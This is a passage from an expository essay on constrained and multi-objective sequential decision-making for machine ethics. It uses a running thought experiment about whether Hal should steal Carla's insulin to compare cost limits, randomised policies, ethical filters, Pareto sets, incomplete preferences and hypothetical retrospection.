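For Hal this is (0.4 − 0) ÷ 0.4 = 1, just enough for a certain theft. He steals as planned, and the ranking holds over time.

With this repair, Hal's situation after an hour doesn't determine his allowance, so he must also remember how likely he was to get there and what he would have done in other situations he might have reached.

The moral problem is more serious. If the first hour had carried a 50 per cent risk of death, Hal's allowance would be 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and he could not steal. With a 90 per cent risk it would be 4, enough for four certain thefts. Hal may therefore steal more after surviving a more dangerous hour, although neither his present need nor Carla's has changed. Carla could fairly object that the danger he survived does not affect her right to her insulin.

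*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives a similar example called "squander or save". A person wants to be broke no more than 30 per cent of the time, on average. Buying a yacht without a lottery win would break that limit, because they would then be broke 40 per cent of the time. But if the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the best plan is to squander the money after a win. What happens after such an unlikely win has little effect on the average, so the limit allows almost anything then.

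### How limits break Bellman's principle

Under Bellman's principle, a policy that is best from the start is also best from every state it can reach. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that when expected frequencies are limited, the only best policy can violate this principle.

In Haviv's example, as Chong and colleagues present it, the agent must spend no more than 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states, on average. With probability 0.5 it ends up in a routine that earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of the time in bad states. Otherwise it can choose a safe routine that pays $10 a step or a riskier one that pays $20 and spends 10 per cent of the time in bad states. Planning to take the riskier routine would exceed the limit, with an average of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 per cent, so the agent must plan to take the safe one. Yet an agent that started at the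 choice between the two routines would take the riskier one, since 10 per cent is within the limit.

The remaining allowance at the choice is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 0.05. It shrinks because the other branch uses up most of the limit, whereas Hal's allowance grew because he would have stolen nothing in the other branch. Chong and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the original policy is still optimal under the adjusted limit. They suspect this wouldn't satisfy Haviv, since one could argue that a limit shouldn't depend on events that can no longer happen.

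Haviv's own solution is to require every possible history to stay within the limit. But then no policy qualifies in the example, because whatever the agent plans, it may end up in the routine where it spends 20 per cent of the time in bad states. In Hal's case, each history contains either one theft or none, so any cap below 1 bans theft completely.

Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to the consequences of decisions. When the agent chooses, it has no control over whether it could have ended up in the bad routine, so that routine shouldn't count, and the riskier option is allowed from the start. By the same reasoning, limits apply more strictly to Hal's plan. His theft after an hour would count as certain, because his earlier risk of dying wasn't a consequence of the decision to steal.

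### Whether to draw lots

If Hal may draw lots, he can do better under the original cap by stealing now with probability 0.4 and otherwise waiting twice. This gives an expected utility of −7.04, the highest possible under the cap. Each 0.1 of theft probability gains 0.34 units of utility if he uses it now, but only 0.1 if he uses it after an hour.

One draw is enough because there is only one limit. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) describes optimal policies in which the number of limits bounds the randomisation needed in any history.

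A penalty for theft can't reproduce this policy. The only candidate is a penalty of 3.4, at which "steal now", "wait twice" and every lottery between them score −8.4, so Hal has no reason, based on the total, to choose a probability of 0.4. More generally, Szepesvári points out that the right weights make the constrained solution one of the best policies, but usually one of infinitely many, some of which break the limits.

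If we rank every policy over the cap below every policy under it, the lottery also shows that this ranking violates independence and continuity. Under independence, a mixture of two policies can't be better than both, but the lottery mixes "steal now" and "wait twice" and is better than either. Under continuity, some gamble between the lottery and "steal now" should be exactly as good as "wait twice", which ranks between them. But adding any chance of "steal now" to the lottery exceeds the cap, so every such gamble is worse than "wait twice".

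Shakerinava and colleagues trace the need to choose at random to a failure of the independence axiom, which strict priority satisfies. A limit can also make the best act depend on where the agent could have started. Szepesvári gives an example with two positions, left and right, in which only the next step counts. Moving from left to right earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second, while staying on the left earns nothing on either. An agent already on the right earns 1 on both. The expected value of the second reward, taken over the possible starting positions, must be at least zero. An agent on the left should then stay there with probability 1/3 if it had a 60 per cent chance of starting there, but with probability 3/4 if the chance was 80 per cent, even though its position and options are the same in both cases.

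Kolker and colleagues suggest that it may not be acceptable to settle a moral choice by chance. Szepesvári says that randomisation is often "too hard to sell" in practice, because people want to know who is accountable for a decision and why it was made. Carefully controlling the sequence of pseudorandom numbers makes a choice reproducible but doesn't explain it. If Hal draws lots and steals as a result, he can't justify the theft to Carla by his need alone, because he would have had the same need if he had drawn the lot for waiting.

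However, "wait, then steal" also leaves the theft to chance, since it depends on whether Hal survives the hour. The lottery has the same probability of theft and the same 0.1 chance that Carla dies, but it reduces Hal's chance of dying from 0.7 to 0.604. Someone who accepts "wait, then steal" because it meets the cap has little reason to reject a lottery that is better for Hal and no worse for Carla. The objection to drawing lots seems more convincing as an objection to the cap, since under either policy, if Hal steals, he knows he is stealing.

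### Limits that apply after every history

Recent work in planning tries to keep limits while preventing a policy from becoming unacceptable partway through. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that can take one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50 per cent chance of being rocky, which would cause wheel damage of 10. Tunnel B is clear. Expected damage must not exceed 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80 per cent of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, expected damage in tunnel A is 8, but the rover still enters under the optimal policy. This meets the limit because expected damage is 2 when the sensor reports no rocks, and the two figures average 5.

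Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They propose requiring that, after every history, the cost so far plus the expected future cost stay within the original limit. They prove that this restores Bellman's principle and that, if any policy meets the requirement, there is an optimal one that doesn't randomise. The agent has to remember the cost it has already incurred, but not what it would have incurred in other branches.

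In Hal's case, the limit again bans stealing. "Wait, then steal" exceeds the cap once he survives the hour, and the lottery exceeds it once he steals. This type of limit works well for quantities that build up gradually, such as fuel use or wear, but any cap below 1 forbids an act that either happens or doesn't.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, consider only future costs. After every history that can occur, the expected future cost must stay within a limit for the current state. Hal's lottery meets a limit of 0.4, because the probability of theft is 0.4 before the draw and no further theft can follow it. "Wait, then steal" still exceeds the limit after an hour.

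This ensures that a plan stays permissible, but not that it still ranks first. Suppose Hal draws the lot for waiting and survives the hour. He planned to wait again, but a new draw with a 0.4 chance of theft would also meet the limit then, and would raise his expected utility from −6 to −5.6. He ruled out this second draw at the start because the first already reached the limit. To keep to his plan, he has to remember the first draw.

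Gan and Mandal show that policies without memory can be worse in such problems, and that finding even an approximately best one is NP-hard. Policies that use the history are, surprisingly, easier to compute. However long the history, the agent stores only two numbers, which are its targets for expected reward and cost from now on. At each step it divides these into targets for the possible next states.

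Memory matters even more if the agent must never exceed a total budget. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) construct a case in which an agent has spent either nothing or its whole budget, with equal probability. It can safely collect a large reward only if it remembers that it has spent nothing. The loss from forgetting grows with the reward and has no upper limit.

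### Ethically compliant systems

In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) use limits to separate a machine's task from its ethics. The designer describes the task as an ordinary Markov decision process and adds a moral principle, a test that every policy either passes or fails. The system then finds the best policy for the task among those that pass.

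It does this with a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum subject to conditions that are themselves weighted sums. The variables are the expected numbers of times that the agent takes each action in each state, with later times usually counting for less. For Hal, without discounting, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the probabilities that he steals at the first and second decisions, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ the probabilities that he waits. Stealing is worth −5, and each hour of waiting costs 0.6 × 10 = 6. The programme is to

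maximise −5*x*₁ − 6*w*₁ − 5*x*₂ − 6*w*₂

subject to *x*₁ + *w*₁ = 1, *x*₂ + *w*₂ = 0.4*w*₁ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 0.4,

with no variable below zero. The two equations ensure that the probabilities match how likely Hal is to reach each decision, and the inequality is the moral principle. The solution is *x*₁ = 0.4, *w*₁ = 0.6, *x*₂ = 0 and *w*₂ = 0.24, which is the lottery. Computers solve such programmes efficiently. Without randomisation the problem is much harder, and Szepesvári shows that even checking whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

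Svegliato and colleagues offer three moral principles, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

- **Divine command theory.** The designer lists forbidden states, and the policy must have no chance of entering any of them.
- **Prima facie duties.** Neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance.
- **Virtue ethics.** In each state, the policy may only do what a moral exemplar has done in that state in a recorded example.

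If theft is a forbidden state, Hal waits twice. If it counts as neglecting a duty, with a penalty of 1 and a tolerance of 0.4, he chooses at random. Under virtue ethics, his action depends on whose example the designer records. Coleman and Feinberg would presumably choose someone who takes the insulin.

They tested the principles on a simulated car crossing a city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. Each road has heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2, and the car can drive at the limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. For three journeys, the table gives the "price of morality", which is how much worse the car does at its task than a car with no moral principle.

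| Principle | Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | No speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Divine command | Also no normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious examples | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
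| Virtue ethics | Also examples that avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The stricter version of divine command theory and the cautious version of virtue ethics reduce the car's performance by the same amount on each of the three journeys. The designer's choice of forbidden states or examples evidently matters more than the theory a principle is named after. On one journey, the car with a tolerance of 9 used its tolerance on the first road by sometimes speeding at random. This is the same type of policy as Hal's lottery, and pedestrians on that road bear the extra risk.

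In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics programmed a car to meet moral requirements. The car could never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. It could speed in light traffic or drive at normal speed in heavy traffic, but the expected number of these violations could not exceed one in total. Each expert programmed the car once by adjusting its rewards and once by specifying duties and a tolerance for violations. All seven produced an optimal policy with exactly one expected violation when they specified duties, but most produced a car that was too aggressive or too cautious when they adjusted rewards. The task took an average of 24 minutes with duties and 45 with rewards.

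Seven people is a small sample, and the task favoured limits because "at most once in expectation" is already a limit. The best policy under such a limit may also be a lottery that no set of rewards would make uniquely optimal. The study therefore gives some evidence that limits are easier to use when people already think in terms of limits, but it doesn't show that people should think that way.

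Sometimes no policy passes the test. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and say that the developer should reconsider its moral implications, and perhaps change the model or the principle if that is safe. A follow-up paper, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021), adds principles based on utilitarianism, the Golden Rule and John Rawls's veil of ignorance. In its simulations, whether any policy passes can depend on the principle.

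For example, if a flood might force Hal to trespass on his way home, a ban on any chance of law-breaking rules out every policy, but under strict priority he should still choose the policy with the lowest risk.

### Removing forbidden acts state by state

A ban on known violations filters out the forbidden acts in each state before the agent chooses. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose a filter based on moral reasons. In their example, a robot must deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, whom the robot could push into the water, and others may already be drowning.

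The robot has rules that link facts to duties, such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them", and may rank some rules above others. In each state, it looks for a set of applicable rules that don't conflict with one another or lose to a higher-ranked rule. The filter then removes every act that breaks any of these rules, and the robot chooses the remaining act that is best for its delivery. When the robot makes a moral mistake, a "moral judge", who may be a person, tells it which duty it neglected and why that duty applied. The robot adds a new rule linking that reason to the duty and ranks it above the rules it was following.

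Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first working version in which the filter handles duties that restrict what the agent may do. A duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, temporarily replaces the delivery as the agent's goal, and a separately trained policy takes over.

Hal might have one rule against taking other people's property and another for saving a life. If the property rule ranks higher, the filter removes theft at both decisions, and Hal waits twice. If saving a life ranks higher, he steals at once. Either ranking is consistent over time, as such a ban is.

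If the rules are unranked, the agent avoids getting stuck by picking one of the conflicting sets of rules at random, and it picks again in each new state. If both sets are equally likely, Hal steals at once with probability 0.5, and his total probability of theft is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. This total depends on how the agent breaks ties and how often it has to choose, whereas the probability in Hal's lottery under a cap at least reflects a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

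A fixed ranking avoids drawing lots but ignores how much is at stake. Dargasz suggests that an agent that ranks rescue above avoiding harm is arguably reasoning soundly if it pushes one person off a bridge to save another from drowning. Many people would disagree, particularly if the rescue might fail. Dargasz discusses, as a problem for the approach, that it neglects consequences and their probabilities. The filter also still needs a probability threshold for acts that might break a rule.

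A filter that checks only the next act can also let an agent walk into a dilemma it could have avoided. If Hal could take a longer road that never floods, the filter would still allow the shorter one, because setting out on it breaks no law. Svegliato and colleagues object to earlier filters for this reason, and their method evaluates the whole policy.

Filters also work poorly for duties that have no deadline. Dargasz imagines people who can't get out of the water by themselves but will never drown. The robot ought to help them eventually, yet no particular delay breaks the rule. Hal's duty to compensate Carla may be similar. If it has no deadline, a filter that only removes forbidden acts would let him put off paying her forever.

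## Leaving some policies unranked

Setting a limit, like setting a weight or an order of priority, requires someone to decide in advance how the considerations compare. Under a more cautious proposal, one policy ranks above another only if it dominates the other. If neither dominates, the two stay unranked, and the planner returns every undominated policy instead of a single winner.

In Hal's dilemma this rule ranks nothing, because none of "steal now" (−5, 1), "wait, then steal" (−8, 0.4) and "wait twice" (−8.4, 0) dominates another. The rule is more useful when Hal can also phone for help. Phoning for both hours (−7.5, 0) dominates "wait twice", so Hal can rule out "wait twice" without deciding how bad a theft is.

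### Planning backwards with sets

In a large problem nobody can list every policy and compare them all. A planner can still work backwards from the horizon, but it has to store a set of worth vectors for each state instead of one number. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020) writes ND(*X*) for the undominated vectors in a set *X*. For each action *a* in state *s*, the planner forms every vector

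*r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *v*(*s*′),

where *r* is the worth of the step and *v*(*s*′) is any vector from the set it has already stored for the next state *s*′. It then pools the vectors for all the actions and applies ND to the pool.

Suppose Hal has a phone. In the last hour, stealing gives (−5, 1), waiting gives (−6, 0) and phoning gives (−5, 0). Phoning dominates the other two, so the planner stores only (−5, 0). At the start, stealing gives (−5, 1). For the other two actions, the planner combines the stored (−5, 0) with the first hour's risk of death, which gives (−8, 0) for waiting and (−7.5, 0) for phoning. The undominated set is (−5, 1) and (−7.5, 0). Hal has seven plans, but the planner compares only three at the start.

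Dropping vectors early is safe if combining them preserves their order. This means that if one continuation is at least as good as another on every consideration, any plan containing the first is at least as good as the same plan with the second. Averaging meets this condition because it multiplies the values of both continuations by the same probability and adds the same amounts to both.

Some considerations fail this condition. Suppose Hal and Carla both need the same single dose, and we want their chances of getting it to be as equal as possible. The agent tosses a coin and gives Hal the dose on heads. On tails, it can either give Carla the dose or toss again. Once the coin has landed tails, a second toss looks fairer because it gives each of them an even chance. Judged from the start, however, giving Carla the dose on tails is fairer, since each then has a 1/2 chance, whereas a second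 toss gives Hal 3/4 and Carla 1/4. A planner that ruled out giving Carla the dose on tails because a second toss is more equal at that point would lose the fairest plan.

Even when early dropping is safe, the sets can become very large. If an action can lead to two states with ten stored vectors each, the planner has a hundred combinations to check for that action alone, and often it can't discard many of them. Suppose a charity makes a series of grants, each twice as large as the last, and each grant goes to one of two villages. Every sequence of choices splits the same total differently, so no plan dominates another. Ten grants give 1,024 undominated plans, and twenty give more than a million. Planners can merge nearly equal vectors by rounding, but this loses some accuracy.

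### The smaller set that weights would choose

A planner can store far fewer plans if it only has to include a best one for every possible weighting. The charity would need only two, because the village with the larger weight should get everything, and all the plans tie if the weights are equal. But the million other plans include every compromise between the villages, and a charity that cares about fairness would probably want one of those. Hal's undominated set is also larger than the set of policies that are best under some weighting, since no penalty for theft makes "wait, then steal" the best policy.

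The comparison changes if Hal may draw lots, because he can then reach any point on the straight line between "wait twice" and "steal now", and a lottery on that line dominates "wait, then steal". *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same shape in general, for problems that run indefinitely and count average costs. Under standard assumptions, the achievable vectors form a solid with flat faces, and the undominated ones form a continuous surface on its boundary. The paper adds that going through all the weights is neither practical nor enough to find that whole surface. Hal's case suggests why, since nearly every penalty selects one end of his line and a penalty of 3.4 makes every lottery on it tie.

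The corners of the surface are a natural summary because lotteries between them produce all its other points. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows that policies without memory or randomisation can reach every corner in the family of problems it constructs, but that the number of corners can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Much of the field has therefore considered exact computation hopeless except in very small problems. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) nonetheless proposes an efficient search for the exact set, and the 2026 paper shows how to obtain it for one problem, remotely estimating a system's state, without explicitly solving any decision process.

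### Can two options have no ranking?

The philosophical case for leaving options unranked is that sometimes there is no ranking to find. This is a stronger reason to keep the undominated set than not having decided on weights yet. Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law. Ruth Chang calls such cases "hard choices". The blog post *nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) explains that the person prefers each option in some respects but has no settled rate for trading those respects off.

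The small-improvement argument is meant to show that leaving two options unranked is different from finding them equally good. Suppose Hal judges neither stealing nor waiting better. He then learns that the stolen insulin is slightly more likely to be enough, which raises the expected utility of stealing from −5 to −4.9. If the two options had been equally good, this improvement would make stealing better. But Hal may well find the choice as hard as before. In that case, stealing was neither better than waiting, nor worse, nor equally good. Chang holds that such options can be "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare, while others say that they can't be compared at all.

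The argument isn't conclusive, because a person would react to the improvement in the same way if they believed that one option was better but didn't know which one. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) identifies another standard reading of Raz's example, on which the person's preferences are indeterminate rather than incomplete. The fact that people have never compared most pairs of options doesn't establish incompleteness either. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, regards a preference as a disposition to rank two options if you compared them. On this view, people can have preferences between options they have never compared, just as a calculator can work out sums it doesn't store.

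Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies leaving fewer pairs of policies unranked than the dominance rule does. That rule leaves committing a trivial trespass to save a million lives unranked against letting them die, and no gain in welfare would change this. A more plausible rule allows a range of weights and ranks one policy above another when it is better at every weight in the range. Doody describes a family of views with this structure in *Hard Choices Made Harder*. Suppose Hal is sure only that the penalty for theft lies between 2 and 4. Then "steal now" ranks above "wait, then steal" because it is better at any penalty below 5, and "wait twice" also ranks above "wait, then steal" because it is better at any penalty above 1. "Steal now" and "wait twice" remain unranked against each other because they tie at a penalty of 3.4, which is inside the range.

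### From stealing to waiting to a worse theft

An agent still has to act when its options are unranked. The obvious rule is that it may take any option as long as it doesn't prefer another one. This rule causes problems when the agent makes a sequence of choices.

Suppose Hal is at Carla's door before the first hour begins. He can walk home and come back, which takes almost no time but weakens him, adding 0.05 to the expected number of deaths. His choices form a three-step tree.

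| Step | Hal can stop here with | Or he can |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At Carla's door | Steal: (−5, 1) | Walk home |
| 2. At home | Wait twice: (−8.4, 0) | Walk back |
| 3. At the door again | Steal: (−5.5, 1) | Walk home and wait: (−8.9, 0) |

Hal may leave at step 1, because waiting is no worse than stealing. He may go back at step 2, because a theft at (−5.5, 1) is no worse than waiting. At step 3 he may steal. If he does all three, he has moved from stealing to waiting and then to a worse version of stealing. He breaks the law just as surely as if he had stolen at once, and he has taken on extra risk without gaining anything.

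Hal can incur a loss of this kind even in the original dilemma if he is able to draw lots. He is permitted to wait at first, since "wait twice" is undominated, and to steal if he survives the hour. If he does both, he has followed "wait, then steal", which is worse than a lottery he could have used.

Hal can always carry on with an undominated plan, because the rest of it stays undominated as he goes. If something dominated the rest of the plan at a later point, he could have included it from the start, and the original plan would have been dominated. But plans he rejected at the start can become undominated later, once the options that dominated them are gone.

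A money pump is a sequence of choices that makes an agent pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Hal's tree is only a weak example, because at each step he may go along with the loss but doesn't have to, so an exploiter couldn't count on him. Still, a rule that allows every step of a plainly bad sequence needs repair.

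### Remembering what you turned down

Hal could refuse anything worse than an option he has already turned down. At home he has turned down a theft at (−5, 1), so he can no longer go back for one at (−5.5, 1). The rule requires some foresight. If he does return to the door, it forbids every remaining option, because each is worse than the earlier theft or the earlier chance to wait, both of which he has turned down. He also has to compare whole plans, including risks he has already survived, because after an hour of waiting, a theft has the same worth for the time that remains, (−5, 1), as the theft he turned down at the start.

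The main objection is that Hal's past shouldn't matter. A stranger who arrived at step 2 with the same options and the same values could go on to steal, while Hal could not. Gustafsson rules out this difference by assuming decision-tree separability, the principle that an option's rational status depends only on the part of the tree the agent can still reach.

Hal might instead stick to the plan he first chose. Gustafsson examines six versions of this idea, and most fare badly because they require people to act against their preferences, to change them, or to care about a past plan for its own sake. The version that suits unranked options is less demanding, since you follow your plan unless you prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson grants that this would block the argument for completeness, but sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan when you prefer neither course. Hal's reason for avoiding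 the worse theft was that a better one was available, and at home it no longer is.

 

Bradley's *Pick the sugar* gives a fuller defence of commitment, using a puzzle from Brian Hedden. On Monday you put $50 in one of two boxes, one with tickets for a safari and the other with tickets for a scuba holiday. On Tuesday you take one box. You can't rank the holidays, and $50 doesn't change that, so on Tuesday you seem free to take the box without the money. Yet you could have had the same holiday and $50 more by putting the money in that box on Monday. Hedden accepts this result, while Adam Elga and Martin Peterson deny that preferences can be incomplete.

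Bradley rejects a different assumption, that an option is permissible whenever you prefer nothing to it. When preferences don't settle a choice, you still have to pick, and some ways of picking are more rational than others. Putting the money in the safari box commits you to taking that box, even if you never made a conscious plan. The commitment only breaks ties, so it never overrides a preference.

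Bradley also considers the view that choosing means adopting one complete ranking and keeping to it. On this view, Hal would settle on a penalty for theft and use it from then on. This ensures consistency, but it rules out compromises that are second best on every ranking, and Bradley wants to keep those available.

### Looking ahead

A third reply is that Hal should foresee the trouble. Gustafsson defends the precaution of avoiding any path that might leave you worse off than the alternative and can't leave you better off. If Hal goes back at step 2, he might end up waiting at (−8.9, 0), which is worse than waiting at (−8.4, 0), and he doesn't prefer the later theft to waiting. So he should stay at home. At step 1 he may then either steal or leave, and he avoids the loss.

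If the last chance to walk home disappears, the precaution requires Hal to steal at once, because leaving might then end in the worse theft and waiting is no better than stealing at once. It is odd that the mere possibility of changing his mind obliges him to commit a theft he doesn't prefer to waiting.

Gustafsson also constructs a longer sequence in which the precaution itself causes the loss. In a version adapted to Hal, he receives four offers, and if he declines them all, he keeps the original theft at (−5, 1).

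| Step | Offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Steal at (−5.5, 1) |
| 2 | Steal at (−6, 1) |
| 3 | Wait at (−8.4, 0) |
| 4 | Wait at (−8.9, 0) |

At step 4 Hal may accept or decline. At step 3 he should therefore accept, because declining might lead to a worse form of waiting and can't lead to anything he prefers. At step 2 he is effectively choosing between a theft at (−6, 1) and waiting at (−8.4, 0), and may choose either. So at step 1 he should accept, because declining might lead to the theft at (−6, 1). He ends up with (−5.5, 1), although he could have had (−5, 1).

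Hal can avoid this by remembering what he has turned down and refusing anything worse. He then can't accept the offer at step 2 after declining the one at step 1, or the offer at step 4 after declining the one at step 3, so he can safely decline the first offer. The argument for completeness therefore depends on assuming that the past doesn't matter. The forum post *there are no coherence theorems* says that money-pump arguments are not theorems and that one of their crucial assumptions is probably false.

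Bradley's reply seems good enough for practical purposes. Gustafsson may be right that a single departure from a plan violates no preference, but an agent with no policy for such cases will sometimes pay and get nothing in return. An agent that uses its past choices to break ties avoids this without overriding any preference, but it can no longer rely on the undominated set alone and must also remember what it has turned down.

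Another forum post, *why not subagents*, describes an agent made of two parts that share a pizza and swap one topping for another only when both prefer the new one. If Hal similarly changed plans only when the new plan was better on each of his considerations, he could never drift into a worse version of an earlier plan. But whether he stole or waited would depend on which plan he started with.

### Hare's two boxes

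Unranked outcomes cause a further problem when chance is involved. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) discusses preferences that small improvements don't settle. In the case Doody sets out, a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes holds a ski holiday and which a beach holiday. You can't rank the holidays, and adding $20 to either one doesn't change that. Somebody then adds $20 to the larger box, and the question is whether you must take that box.

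Hare thinks you should choose the larger box, because each box gives an even chance of either holiday and the larger one also contains $20. The opposing view is that, however the coin landed, you don't prefer the larger box's contents to the other's. The comparison is either between skiing with $20 and the beach, or between the beach with $20 and skiing.

Doody shows that four principles conflict here. You should be indifferent between options that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so you should be indifferent between the boxes without the money. You should prefer an option that is better however the coin lands, so you should prefer the larger box with $20 to the same box without it. If you prefer one thing to a second and are indifferent between the second and a third, you should prefer the first to the third, so you must prefer the larger box with $20 to the other box.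 But by the fourth principle, you need not prefer one option to another if it is not better in any possible case.

Philosophers remain divided. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues for comparing the probabilities of outcomes even when some outcomes have no ranking, which favours Hare's answer. The dispute matters for planning because backward planning with averages also leads to taking the $20. Both boxes have the same average worth for skiing and for the beach, and the larger has more money, so it dominates. Comparing the boxes case by case would leave them unranked. An ordinary Markov decision process doesn't contain the information for that comparison, because it gives the probabilities of each policy's histories but not which history of one policy would have occurred alongside which history of another.

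### Planning with partly ordered goals

Recent planners let users leave some goals unranked from the start. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose robot bee pollinates his flowers. Bob most wants the bee to pollinate tulips and then another type. He least wants it to pollinate only daisies, only orchids or nothing. He can't compare the two outcomes in between, which are pollinating two types without starting with tulips and pollinating only tulips.

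The user writes each goal in a formal language that can express the order of events. The method builds an automaton, a simple machine that tracks which goals a history has met, and combines it with the Markov decision process. It then turns the partial order into several probabilities to maximise. In one version, each is the probability of getting a particular outcome or one ranked above it. For Bob, these are the chances of getting the best outcome, the best or the first middle outcome, and the best or the second middle outcome. Rahmani and colleagues prove that a policy undominated on these probabilities is also undominated under the user's partial order, and they call such a policy "most preferred".

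Hal's outcomes can have the same structure. The best is that he steals nothing and nobody dies, and the worst is that he steals and someone dies. A theft without a death and a death without a theft are between these two and are not ranked against each other.

| Policy | Best outcome | Best, or theft without a death | Best, or death without a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal now | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Wait, then steal | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
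| Wait twice | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |

All three policies are again undominated. Rahmani and colleagues pick one by weighting the columns. Equal weights give "wait twice", while a weight of 0.8 on the middle column and 0.1 on each of the others gives "steal now", so the choice of weights settles the comparison that the user left open.

In the simulated garden, the robot had enough charge for 12 steps, and rain or a bird could delay it. The combined model had 36,649 states. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each of three versions of the method, and no resulting policy dominated another from the same version. But the policies differed widely. One set of weights gave a 0.689 chance of two types of flowers with tulips not first and a 0.181 chance of tulips alone. Another set gave chances of 0.011 and 0.741 for the same outcomes. The test confirms that the method finds undominated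 policies, but it gives Bob no reason to choose between these two because his stated preferences don't favour either.

Later papers extend the approach to settings with more than one agent. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) applies it to games, and *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) looks for equilibria between agents with partly ordered goals.

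*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses an earlier step, learning the partial order from a person's comparisons instead of asking for it in full. A person who prefers neither of two outcomes may find them equally good or may be unable to compare them. One way to tell is the small-improvement test, which involves slightly improving one outcome and asking again.

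## Judging policies by the regret they would justify

A planner that returns every undominated policy leaves someone else to choose among them. One way to choose is to imagine each possible outcome of a policy and ask whether, looking back from that outcome, adopting the policy was defensible. Hansson developed this procedure in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007) for people facing risky moral decisions. Kolker and colleagues turned it into an algorithm and designed the Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process so that the algorithm could compare whole policies.

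### Justified regret

Hansson, a philosopher, begins with the everyday warning "you will regret it." Regret is a poor guide under uncertainty, because people also regret good decisions. If you turn down a risky investment and the company then booms, you may regret it and still think you decided correctly on the evidence you had. Hansson therefore asks instead whether you should have acted differently, given what you knew at the time and the values you hold now.

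Whichever outcome follows a decision, the person who made it can defend it by appealing to the other outcomes that were possible. Suppose a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building, and no fire breaks out. The owner can point to the fires that might have happened. Suppose instead that there is a fire, and the owner had decided against a far more expensive sprinkler system. The owner may regret this but can reply that a fire was improbable and that the sprinklers would have used money needed elsewhere.

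The aim is to find an option that you could defend from every viewpoint. Nobody can examine every possible future, so Hansson recommends looking for the ones in which each option would be hardest to defend. The viewpoints should also be comparable. If you can have either €10,000 in a month or a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning €30,000 in a year, you should imagine looking back on either choice after a year, when you would know the result of the draw.

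Sometimes no option is defensible from every viewpoint. For these cases, Hansson writes *f*(*a*, *v*) for the degree to which option *a* violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint *v*, and chooses the option with the smallest value of

max over *v* of *f*(*a*, *v*).

Under this rule, you compare each option's least defensible outcome and choose the option for which that outcome is most defensible. The evaluation *f* accounts for the probabilities you knew when you decided, but the rule doesn't multiply *f* by the probability of the viewpoint.

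Hansson objects to expected utility because people rarely stand by it after an accident. A company seldom says that a fatal accident was an acceptable part of maximising total utility, and investigators ask how to prevent the next one. Hansson accepts expected utility when many cases average out, as with a seat-belt law expected to cut road deaths from 400 to 300 a year, but he rejects the same argument for unique decisions such as Hal's. Expected utility may also struggle to represent the moral significance of risks that never materialise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Hansson's work on this point.

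One objection is that looking back adds nothing if you keep your present values and information. Hansson replies that imagining a particular outcome makes people take it more seriously and notice who bears the risk and who benefits. That may well be true of people, but a machine gains nothing from imagining an outcome vividly, so the procedure is useful to it only if it makes the right comparisons.

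### From single acts to policies

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, programmed a first version of this method for single acts. They illustrate it with Hansson's choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. If you take the apple, you can justifiably regret giving up an even chance of something far better, but if you toss the coin and lose, you can't justifiably regret the toss, because the gamble was worth taking. They call justified regret "negative retrospection" to distinguish a flaw in the decision from a feeling about it.

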